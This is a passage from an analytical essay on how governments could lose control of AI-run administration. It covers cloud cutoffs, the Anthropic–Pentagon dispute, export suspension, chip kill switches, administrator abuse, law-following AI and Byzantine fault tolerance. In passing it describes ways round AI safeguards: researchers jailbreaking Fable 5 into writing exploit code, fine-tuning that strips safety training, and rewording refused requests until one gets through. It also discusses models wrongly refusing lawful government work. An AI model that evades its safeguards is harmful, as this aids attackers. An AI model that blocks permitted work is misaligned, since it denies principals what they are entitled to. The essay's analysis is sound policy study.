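Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that Microsoft was "not a government or a country" and that, like every company, it decided what to offer its customers. He also said the reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records and had not read the unit's stored content. A host can evidently learn much about a customer from how much storage the customer uses and which services it pays for.

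The withdrawal may have had little effect on the unit. It had apparently moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's article, weeks before Microsoft acted, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to a request for comment on this. An intelligence unit with skilled engineers, early warning and another willing host can keep operating when a provider withdraws service, but a benefits ministry might have none of these advantages.

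Many people who object to what happened to Khan will approve of what happened to Unit 8200. But a company that can refuse to serve an abusive surveillance programme can also refuse to serve a tax office. Whom it refuses depends on its judgement and the pressure on it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Both customers used services that Microsoft ran. A developer that delivers a model into a customer's own systems keeps much less control. How much it keeps became a central issue in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

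American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

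The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the concerns understandable, but told Anthropic that other suppliers would "never hold any veto power" over his department. On 24 February 2026 he gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The Act lets the US government direct private production. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating it a supply chain risk.

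The Pentagon's written justification relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to its model after delivery. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told an appeals court that it could not see into the deployed model and had no "kill switch" for it, and that the Pentagon could test models before using them. The government then backed away from the claim, and in the California case neither side disputed that Anthropic lacked such access. The version of Claude for national security work records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic couldn't enforce even the two prohibitions by technical means, because they existed only in the contract.

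Two courts have ruled in opposite ways, under different statutes. On 27 August 2026 the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had no basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design the model to refuse work the contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant to the legal question.

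On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending. Morse expected the court to grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can still remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. The September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

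The two courts are easier to reconcile on the technical question. Anthropic could not reach the copy that the Pentagon was running, but it would train the next one, so its remaining power was over updates. A minor episode in 2025 gives an idea of what that power could do. The ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Nothing in the court's record suggests malice or even negligence, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A ministry whose new model refused to process certain claims would be in the same position, but it might not immediately know whether the refusals were accidental.

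The Pentagon also used Claude through the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies. Whoever ran those platforms could presumably suspend an account or replace a program, even though Anthropic had no such switch.

### Who switched off Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's commercial customers had much less protection because they were sending their requests to a service that the company could close. Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026 and disabled both for every customer three days later.

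According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government prohibited access to the model by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Its other models remained available.

The government did not publish the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, press reports said it came from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and its most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but a ban covering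 every foreigner was unprecedented.

The government was concerned that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could do the same. That is plausible, but the company was testing its own product. Anthropic nonetheless trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

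Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he kept the right to reimpose the restrictions and that some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch".

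The description is fair about access. One government took a product away from foreign ministries, hospitals and companies in an evening with an unpublished letter, and the company complied, although it wanted to serve them. The case is much weaker evidence about how a cutoff would affect a whole administration. The models had been on sale for only three days, so hardly any agency can have depended on them, and an agency could have gone back to an older Claude model. If the order had covered every model from American developers, a ministry that had stopped training caseworkers would have had few alternatives.

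The government's stated motive was security, and nobody has shown that it wanted to influence decisions in other countries. But a state that could stop another country's benefits system would have influence over that country's decisions, perhaps without making an explicit threat.

### The fire in Daejeon

Whoever holds a building can also lose control of it. On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were moving backup batteries out of a server room at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, the South Korean government's main data centre. Firefighters needed about 22 hours to put it out, partly because they could not simply flood a room full of government servers.

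The fire destroyed 96 systems, but the government had to shut down everything in the building. It first gave the total as 647 systems, then corrected this to 709 about two weeks later, after it had recovered the software that held the full inventory. Mobile identity cards, postal banking and the system that locates emergency callers failed or ran with difficulty.

About six in seven of the systems were down only because they shared a building with the others. Recovery still took about three months, because the power, cooling and network equipment had to work again before anyone could restart the servers, and many systems depended on others that were still down.

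Most of the data survived, except for the working documents that civil servants had stored on a shared government drive. The drive held about 858 terabytes and had no backup outside the building. Officials said it was too big to copy. Some ministries had told their staff to keep all their work there and lost years of files.

The fire at the centre was not an attack, but it disrupted the Korean government about as much as an intruder could have hoped to, without any hacking. If the ministry used an AI decision system, it would need to back up the weights, the standing instructions and the surrounding code as well as the registers, and keep those copies in a second building with enough suitable chips to run them. Without those chips, a copy of the weights would be of little use in paying next month's benefits.

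### Who owns the machines

Few countries have many suitable chips to spare. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 large AI computing clusters. By March 2025, about 75% of the computing power in the dataset was in the United States and about 15% was in China. These figures show where known machines were located, not who owned or rented them, and the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. Counting secret clusters, which are probably more common in China, would change the proportions. Private companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the dataset, up from about 40% in 2019, and governments and universities owned most of the rest.

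Market shares in cloud computing measure what customers spend. For the third quarter of 2025, the market researcher Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon received 29% of world spending on cloud infrastructure services, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Much of this money pays for ordinary storage and computing, so the shares are a poor measure of AI computing alone. They also leave out machines that a company uses only for its own products. This omission matters a great deal for a firm like Meta, which owns many AI chips but does not run a major cloud business.

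Synergy estimates that the same three companies had about 70% of the European market in 2025, and that European providers together had about 15%. A European ministry that moves from Microsoft to Amazon can escape a decision by Microsoft, but an order from the US government would bind both companies.

These figures are from 2025, and companies have been building data centres so fast since then that the exact shares will have changed. A country's share of the world total is also a poor measure of whether it could run its own administration. Deciding a million benefit claims a year takes far fewer chips than training a leading model, perhaps a few racks of machines. Many governments could afford these, but they cannot easily make the chips themselves. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced AI chips that governments can buy, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them.

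### Switches inside the chip

American politicians have looked for ways to control these chips after the sale, mainly because smugglers have taken restricted ones to China. The mildest proposal is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its built-in secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Because the signal has to go both ways, a chip that replies after t milliseconds can be at most 100t kilometres away.

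For example, an exporter might have sold chips to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a trusted server in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If a smuggler had taken it to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 45 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be congested. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could also leave a small computer in Malaysia to send replies in place of the missing chip.

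A location check shows where a chip is, but it can't show what the chip is calculating or shut it down. A remote off-switch would make a shutdown possible. In one design, the chip shuts down when it receives a signed command. In another, it works only with a licence that expires, say, every 30 days, and stops if the issuer doesn't renew it. An owner can block the command by disconnecting the chip from the internet, but a disconnected chip that needs a licence still stops when the licence expires. The second design is therefore more effective against smugglers, but it is also more dangerous for a ministry that has done nothing wrong.

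Members of both US parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require location verification on export-controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law, make exporters report chips that have been diverted or tampered with, and have the government study further security mechanisms. It would not itself require chips to have an off-switch. The bill will lapse at the beginning of January 2027 unless it has become law.

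Nvidia strongly opposes off-switches. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw that owners could not control and that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government design for encrypted telephones that gave officials a way to listen in. Researchers found weaknesses in it, and the government eventually abandoned it. Reber also argued that customers abroad would stop trusting American technology.

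Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this. A few days earlier, the Chinese internet regulator had summoned the company over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market. But the technical argument is good. An off-switch needs a signing key, and anyone who steals that key, or who bribes or has legal power over the person who holds it, can use the switch. An attacker with one stolen key could in a single day stop every agency that uses the chips, even if the agencies had separate staff, software and models.

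Nvidia's objection is only partly convincing, because users of its chips already depend on the company's security. Nvidia signs the low-level software for the chips, and somebody who stole the signing key and got into the update channel could do a great deal of harm today. An off-switch would make that harm quicker and easier. The objection is also weak against location checks alone, and in December 2025 Nvidia itself announced optional software that lets data-centre operators see where their chips are. A careful ministry may still dislike the software, since the chips must be able to contact an outside server.

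### What each remedy leaves in place

A government that builds its own data centre no longer depends on a landlord or cloud administrator who answers to another country, but it still needs foreign chips and updates for them. If the seller's government stops exports, the installed chips keep working at first, and because chips normally last about five years, the owner has time to look for others. An off-switch that shut the chips down unless their licences were renewed every 30 days would shorten that time to a month. Owning the building also doesn't protect against fire, as South Korea found, and it gives the administrators' powers to the government's own employees and the rulers who command them.

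Downloadable weights give the best protection against a refusal like the Fable 5 suspension. Once the ministry has a copy, neither the developer nor the developer's government can withdraw it remotely, but they can withhold the next version. The ministry would then have to correct faults itself or live with them, and after some years its model would be noticeably worse than those its opponents use to write misleading documents. The model also keeps whatever behaviour the developer trained into it, including any secret loyalty. If the ministry runs the model on a rented American server, the cloud company or the US government could still cut it off.

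A contract can require the host to give notice, return the data in a usable form and help with the move. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers some of these rights regardless of their contract terms. It limits the notice period to two months and normally allows 30 days for the transfer. These rights help when a supplier raises its prices or disapproves of a customer, but they are much weaker against a state, because a supplier ordered to suspend service immediately will obey and let the customer sue. Microsoft promised European governments in April 2025 that it would fight any order to suspend its cloud services there in court, but a ministry would still have to pay benefits while the case was being decided.

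Leaving a provider takes time even when everyone cooperates. ASIS International cited an estimate that removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems would take at least three months, because operators would have to rework the data they fed into the model and check that its replacement performed as expected. If a benefits ministry needed the same three months but got only one month's notice, it would be without its system for two months. At a million claims a year, about 167,000 people would apply in that time. The ministry could shorten the gap by keeping its test cases, instructions and data in forms that another model can use, and by moving a small share of its claims to another host once a year. The yearly move would also test its right to leave, which may be of very little use if nobody has ever exercised it.

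For most governments, it probably makes sense to start with the cheapest measures, which are keeping copies of everything at a second site and rehearsing the move there, and then to keep downloadable model weights for the payments that people cannot live without. A national data centre makes sense for a country that fears its supplier's government more than its own officials' mistakes, but it will appeal less to countries where people fear their own government.

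## Misuse by administrators and lawful rulers

In a national data centre, the administrator with access to the benefits system is a public employee who answers to the government. Suppose she adds a line to the standing instructions for housing benefit, which she has the right to edit and changes every week. The new line tells the system to ask claimants in 30 districts for a second proof of tenancy. This would be sensible administration if those districts had a record of forged tenancy agreements, but it would be capture if the minister had picked them because they voted against him.

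Security software mostly looks for behaviour that is unusual for an account. This works fairly well against a thief who logs in from abroad, but much less well against the account's owner. Suppose the ministry's administrators make 250,000 privileged changes a year, one of which is an abuse. If the software flags 1% of the innocent changes and has a 50% chance of flagging the abuse, investigators would have to check about 2,500 false alarms a year to look for an abuse that may not have been flagged. Even if they opened the right alarm, they would see an administrator making a change she was allowed to make. To recognise the abuse, they would have to know why somebody chose those 30 districts.

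If an administrator abuses her access rights on her own initiative, her employer can dismiss her. When a minister orders the abuse, the employer itself is responsible, and only people outside the ministry, such as judges, members of parliament, independent prosecutors and journalists, can do much about it. They have to argue about law, for example whether the minister had the authority to give the order.

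### Albania's AI minister and the agency that runs it

The Albanian government presented Diella as a way to stop officials from misusing their authority. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) launched it in January 2025 as a chatbot for e-Albania, the state's online portal. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama gave it the title of minister and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". It has no ministry, staff or budget of its own. AKSHI developed Diella and still runs it, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026).

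Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. The presidential decree that appointed the cabinet on 15 September did not list Diella among the ministers, but made Rama responsible for the virtual minister's "establishment and functioning", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). This gives Rama control of the system but leaves open who is liable for any decision it might make. The opposition Democratic Party has taken that question to the Constitutional Court.

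In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) placed AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. The investigation at the time covered 12 tenders, mainly for maintaining the servers of important state institutions, according to Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest*. By August 2026 it had grown to 19 procedures worth up to about 59 million euros in total (Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026)). Prosecutors allege that senior officials chose the winners in advance and steered the money to companies connected with two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj.

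The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, found that the alleged bribes included cash in wine boxes. The most serious allegation concerns Gerond Meçe, a technology entrepreneur whose company had filed complaints against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. According to his account in OCCRP's investigation, men in a car with a police siren seized him in August 2025, put a hood over his head, threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the complaints, and released him after he agreed. Prosecutors suspect that the group behind the tenders organised the kidnapping.

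No court has ruled on whether these accusations are true. Nobody had been indicted by August, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), and an appeals court has overturned part of the asset seizure. In mid-November Karçanaj was required to report to prosecutors. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and there is no evidence that anyone used Diella for wrongdoing.

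Rigging a tender through Diella would have been difficult because Diella has played only a small part in tenders. In September 2026, a year after the appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) concluded that Diella's role remained unclear. The head of the procurement agency told BIRN that the project was still in development and officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* reports that Rama had said earlier in the year that Diella would not make final decisions.

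The government plans to give Diella more work. On 17 November Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement, in which AI will analyse risks and prepare documents. Businesses will no longer collect certificates for each bid, because Diella will manage a virtual file on every company (*Rama on the new procurement model*). He also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, for part of the procurement work.

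The virtual file could be more useful to a corrupt administrator than the AI's ranking of the bids. If somebody removed a tax certificate from a competitor's file, the software might correctly reject his bid as incomplete. He could still complain, but he would first have to prove that the certificate had been there. According to prosecutors, the group had to frighten Meçe because he could challenge its tenders. People who controlled the files might be able to exclude a competitor from a tender more quietly.

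Rama answers that anyone with concerns will be able to check the whole process by hand, according to *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. This is a good safeguard if the losing bidder sees the original records and the people who run the system cannot edit them. AKSHI's past gives some reason for doubt, because it conducted a number of its contracts under procedures classified as state secrets. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, warned that AI could become a black box that centralises power if the system that introduces it lacks integrity. She has a political interest in saying so, but she is right to worry, because the people who maintain a computer can be bribed even if it can't.

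### DOGE at the Treasury and Social Security

Albanian prosecutors suspect officials of breaking the state's rules. In the United States, the government itself gave a new group of staff access to its systems in 2025, and the courts had to decide whether this was legal.

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team then associated with Elon Musk, on 20 January 2025. His executive order required agencies to give it full access to their unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. DOGE soon turned to the Treasury's payment system, which pays out more than five trillion dollars a year for most of the federal government.

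The New York Times reported, citing internal emails, that Trump's appointees wanted to use this system to withhold foreign aid. David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, objected that the department had no legal authority to stop a payment that another agency had certified. He was soon on leave and retired at the end of January. The new Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, approved the team's access.

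The Treasury assured Congress that the access would be read-only. But on 5 February Marko Elez, a member of the team, received permission to change data in one of the payment databases. A Treasury official told the court that this was a mistake, that staff corrected it the next day, and that the logs contained no sign that Elez had altered anything. Elez also broke Treasury rules by sending two officials at another agency an unencrypted spreadsheet containing some personal information.

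Nineteen states sued, and on 8 February a federal judge in New York blocked the team's access. Judge Jeannette Vargas extended the ban two weeks later. She found that the Treasury had probably acted unlawfully by granting access hurriedly, without properly considering the risks. In April and May, she allowed access for team members whom the department had since trained and vetted. The case was mostly about procedure, so a government willing to follow the procedure can get the access.

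The Social Security Administration holds records on the earnings, health and bank accounts of nearly everyone in the United States. In March 2025 Judge Ellen Hollander, in Maryland, found that DOGE's search for fraud was essentially a "fishing expedition" and barred its staff from records that identified people. On 6 June the Supreme Court voted six to three to lift her order while the case continued, and the majority gave very little explanation.

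In August 2025, after the Supreme Court's decision, the agency's chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged that DOGE staff had put a copy of its main database of Social Security numbers, covering more than 300 million people, in a cloud environment without independent security oversight. The agency replied that the data were secure. In January 2026 the Justice Department had to correct evidence it had given in the Maryland case. DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved, and the agency could not tell exactly what they had put there. One staff member had signed an agreement with an advocacy group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states. The agency said it had found no evidence that the group received any data, and that it had not known of these events when it gave its original evidence.

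The officials who would normally investigate such matters had become weaker. Four days after taking office, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. In September 2025 a judge found that the dismissals broke the law but declined to reinstate those who had sued. Social Security still had an inspector general's office able to investigate, and in March 2026 the Washington Post reported that it was examining a complaint that a former DOGE engineer had taken copies of restricted databases with him. The allegation remained unproven. By then DOGE no longer existed as a central body, according to the head of the federal personnel office, though some of its staff had taken permanent posts in the agencies.

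It is hard to say whether any of this was capture, because almost all the evidence is about reading data, and the courts disagreed about whether the staff had the authority to do even that. The wish to hold back foreign aid came closest to steering decisions. The states could go to court within days because newspapers had learned of the access, partly through Lebryk's sudden departure. A payment system without career officials would have carried out or rejected the same order, but there would have been no resignation to alert the newspapers.

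### Six surveillance and enforcement systems compared

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, had expected governments' misuse of AI systems to differ greatly between democracies and other regimes. They selected six systems from different kinds of regimes, each with credible evidence of AI and enough public information in English. Each system also had to fit an existing classification of surveillance, predictive policing or information control. They traced the systems through ten stages, from the original idea to the current state, using procurement notices, audits, leaked screenshots and press investigations.

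| System | Where | Use | What happened to oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJOP | Xinjiang, China | Collects data on residents and flags them to the police | Little public information about any |
| Sfera | Moscow | Payment by face in the metro, later used to find protesters | The biometrics law exempts police and security services |
| Lavender | Gaza (Israeli army) | Recommends people as military targets | Analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on a check |
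| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Find suspects in crowds | Operators have wide discretion |
| Flock Safety | United States | Cameras that read number plates | Users must log a reason for each search, but often write a vague one |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Looks for welfare fraud | The city published the test results and ended the project |

Sania and colleagues call a system centralised if the executive largely controls it and it draws on many sources of data. IJOP and Sfera are the most centralised of the six. Fewer people inside such a system could veto a use of it, and a ruler can more easily exempt it from the law or influence its supervisors. The Moscow authorities introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay for the metro. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for protesting, and many former protesters reported arrests before major holidays, when no protest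 had yet taken place. The police could use a benefits register with everyone's current address in the same way.

Flock Safety's number-plate cameras suggest that splitting up a system may not be enough to prevent misuse. They operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and many belong to businesses or homeowners' associations whose members have no legal training. Informal sharing has let federal agencies get around state laws on number-plate data. Flock cannot detect when a user abuses the system, and no single person or office is responsible for all of it. If a court stops one police department, thousands of other customers can continue.

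The study included only systems that fit a category associated with authoritarian practices, so it isn't surprising that all six have features that help such practices. Its results therefore don't show how often government AI leads to abuse, or whether centralised systems are worse on average. The study acknowledges that six very different cases do not support wide generalisations, and it leaves features that protect people for later research. The cases do show that abuse is possible under either design and in a democracy, and that it doesn't require very capable AI, since IJOP reportedly used simple rules to decide whom to detain.

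Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck is the closest of the six to Leila's housing benefit. The city built the system itself, and its developers found in tests before the pilot that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch nationality. The city had also measured the existing process, and its evaluation data showed that the new system performed worse. Officials then abandoned SlimmeCheck, the only one of the six to be formally dismantled. This is encouraging, but the officials had no political reason to want wrong answers, and a minister who did want them would regard the same test results as a success.

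### AI that refuses

Judges and auditors usually act after an order has taken effect. A model that refused an unlawful order would stop it before then, as a reluctant official might. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should obey their principals only within the law. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for whoever commands them. An AI loyal only to a head of state would be such a henchman.

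Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate statutes into code, which doesn't work for a phrase like "reasonable suspicion". O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can read and apply laws written in ordinary language, so developers can train them to follow core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They also want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, which would not require giving the agents rights.

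Some developers have already adopted similar rules. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave. It starts from the same premise as Forethought, that a usurper needs soldiers and officials. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help a usurper, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude should consider whether somebody is gaining power through a fair process or through fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the action is open or secret. The constitution forbids Claude to help with the most extreme seizures of power, whatever the arguments for doing so.

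OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, says less about how to recognise an illegitimate order. The December 2025 version tells models to comply with applicable law and sets red lines against facilitating persecution or mass surveillance and against eroding participation in civic processes.

Rules of this kind are most useful against blatant orders. An order to cut off the pensions of everyone who signed an opposition petition would be easy for a model to recognize as abuse. But the administrator's line about a second proof of tenancy contains only a list of districts. The model handles one claim at a time and has no information about who drew up the list or why. A human caseworker might recognize the districts from election results in the newspaper and become suspicious. A minister can also divide an order into parts that each look harmless and give them to separate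 agents.

An administrator or ruler can also try repeatedly. If a model refuses an outrageous request 99% of the time, someone who submits 100 different wordings has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent. A human official would remember the first attempt and probably report the second. OpenAI's Model Spec, however, says a model should not make itself an enforcer of the law, for instance by whistleblowing, and Anthropic's constitution rules out unauthorised whistleblowing, at least for now. This restraint is reasonable, because models make mistakes and an invented accusation could ruin somebody, but it means the person who gave the order might be the only one who learns that the model refused it. A ministry could solve much of this problem by automatically sending every refusal to an office outside its control.

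### Who decides what the law means

Many government orders are neither clearly lawful nor clearly unlawful, so a law-following model has to rely on someone's interpretation. The executive's lawyers are available within hours, but they work for the person whose orders are in question. In a 2002 memo, US Justice Department lawyers defined torture so narrowly that interrogators could treat brutal methods as legal. The department withdrew the memo in 2004, so a model that deferred to government lawyers would have cooperated for two years. In February 2025 President Trump issued an order binding all executive branch employees to his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. If a ministry applied this rule to its AI, a law-following model would behave much like one that simply obeyed the president.

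Courts are more independent but slow, and they usually rule only after somebody has sued. The model could instead predict what a court would decide, but it would still need a rule for how much doubt about an order's legality justifies refusing it. Suppose the probability that an order is unlawful is p, obeying an unlawful order does harm H, and refusing a lawful one does harm C. Refusing is better if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, that is, if p exceeds C/(H + C). If a minister orders the deletion of records that a court may need, H might be nine times C, and the model should refuse if the chance of illegality is above 10%. If the minister changes a savings limit in a way that may slightly exceed his powers, refusing could hold up thousands of payments, whereas a court could easily correct any wrong payments later. With C four times H, the model should obey unless the chance of illegality is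 above 80%.

Choosing H and C in the formula is a political decision. A developer who thinks delaying government policy does great harm would train a much more obedient model than one who worries mostly about coups, even if both had read the same statutes.

### When rulers change the law

A ruler with enough support can misuse power without breaking the law. On 23 March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. The vote took place under heavy intimidation, and the Communist members were absent, many of them in prison. An AI system that strictly followed the law and accepted the Act as valid would have carried out the laws the cabinet made under it.

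The proposal in *Law-Following AI* offers some protection because constitutions are usually harder to change than ordinary statutes. Anthropic's constitution goes beyond the law. It says that laws may fail to anticipate what AI makes possible, or may change in ways that make dangerous concentrations of power more likely, and that Claude can then consider what checks and balances are meant to prevent. This would give a model grounds to refuse to carry out a law like Germany's Enabling Act of 1933. The model would also have to distinguish such a law from an unpopular but legitimate reform, such as a new parliamentary majority's decision to reduce the powers of a court. Experienced constitutional lawyers disagree about cases like these, and Anthropic, as a private company in the United States, has no obvious authority to settle them for a country such as Albania.

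Rulers can also change the model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Developers can try to screen such training on their own service, but not on weights that a ministry has downloaded. Running its own copy protects a government well against a foreign supplier, but also lets it train out refusals as soon as they become inconvenient. Governments may also obtain different models from the start, since Anthropic says that its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

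### A veto for the developer

But a model that still refuses some government orders may give its supplier a say in an elected government's policy. The Pentagon pressed this objection in its dispute with Anthropic, and it is a serious one. If voters choose a party that promised stricter rules for housing benefit, no company should be able to block the change by training a model to treat it as persecution.

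How far a model's refusal can block a policy depends on who else can do the work. If an official refuses, the minister can ask another, and if a company refuses, he can hire a competitor. But if the model handles every claim and the ministry has dismissed its caseworkers, a refusal stops the policy. Millions of identical refusals would then result from one decision about training, perhaps made by a few employees of a foreign company who did not have this policy in mind. An order that the model wrongly accepts would also be carried out everywhere, because the same training shapes every decision.

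Parliament could take over part of that decision from the developer by writing the most important refusals into law. For example, a statute could require the developer to make the benefits system reject any instruction that treats claimants differently according to how their district voted, and forbid the ministry to remove this rule. A ruler who controls parliament could still repeal the rule, but only by a public vote, which is easier to notice than an edit to the standing instructions.

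For other disputed orders, the ministry could keep enough caseworkers to carry out by hand what the model refuses, with a named official signing each order. If the model wrongly refused one lawful decision in a thousand, a ministry with a million claims a year would have to process 1,000 by hand. At an hour and a half each, that is about a year's work for one caseworker. A lawful government could then carry out its policy after a short delay, even if the developer disagreed with it. A minister who wanted to hold up 200,000 claims in hostile districts would need far more caseworkers and would have to ask them to do it.

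## Running the system on many machines and several models

When a ministry keeps enough caseworkers to handle refused orders, a minister needs their cooperation. Engineers can create a similar need through replication, in which several machines compute the same decision separately and an outcome takes effect only if enough of them agree. A rogue administrator might make one machine refuse Leila's claim, but she would still be paid if the others approved it.

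### Why one liar takes four machines

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some of them may be traitors. Computer scientists therefore call a system Byzantine fault tolerant if it keeps working correctly while some of its machines send false or contradictory messages. The paper proves that, if messages are unsigned, a system needs at least 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f faulty ones, so it needs four machines to tolerate one and seven to tolerate two.

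Three machines are not enough to withstand one liar. The two honest ones could outvote it if every machine saw the same three votes, but a liar can tell different machines different things. Suppose machine A announces the outcome of Leila's claim to machine B, which pays the money, and machine C, which updates the benefits register. B and C then compare what they heard. If A is honest and tells both to pay, C may lie to B and claim that A said "refuse". If A is the liar, it may tell B to pay and C to refuse, and C will truthfully report "refuse" to B. B hears the same messages in both cases, so because it has to pay when A is honest, it also pays when A is lying. By the same reasoning, C follows what A told it and records a refusal, so Leila is paid for a claim that the register shows as refused.

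A fourth machine, D, solves the problem. If A is honest and C lies, B receives "pay" from A and D and "refuse" only from C, so it pays. If A is the liar, B, C and D accurately pass on to one another what A sent, so all three have the same three reports and reach the same result. Six machines are too few to cope with two liars. If six were enough, three machines could cope with one liar by each doing the work of two, but three machines cannot cope with one liar.

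Allowing the machines' answers to differ slightly doesn't reduce the number of machines needed. Lamport and his co-authors show that it takes as many generals to agree to attack within ten minutes of one another as to agree on an exact time. The same would be true of machines that only had to agree on a payment to within a few euros.

Unforgeable signatures help much more, because C can no longer fake a message from A. The honest machines can then agree with one another however many dishonest ones there are, although a dishonest majority could still outvote them on Leila's claim. But the paper assumes that a machine can tell when a message is missing. On an ordinary network, a machine can't distinguish a late message from one that was never sent, so designers generally need 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f dishonest ones, even with signatures. A ministry should therefore plan for four machines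 to tolerate one dishonest machine, or seven to tolerate two.

These numbers are counts of machines, but a hijacker takes over accounts, contracts or buildings, and any one of these can give access to several machines. If one administrator can log in to all seven machines, anyone who steals her password can make all seven give false answers. The machines need different administrators, preferably with different employers. A country that owns few suitable chips may have to rent some of the machines abroad.

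### From identical copies to different models

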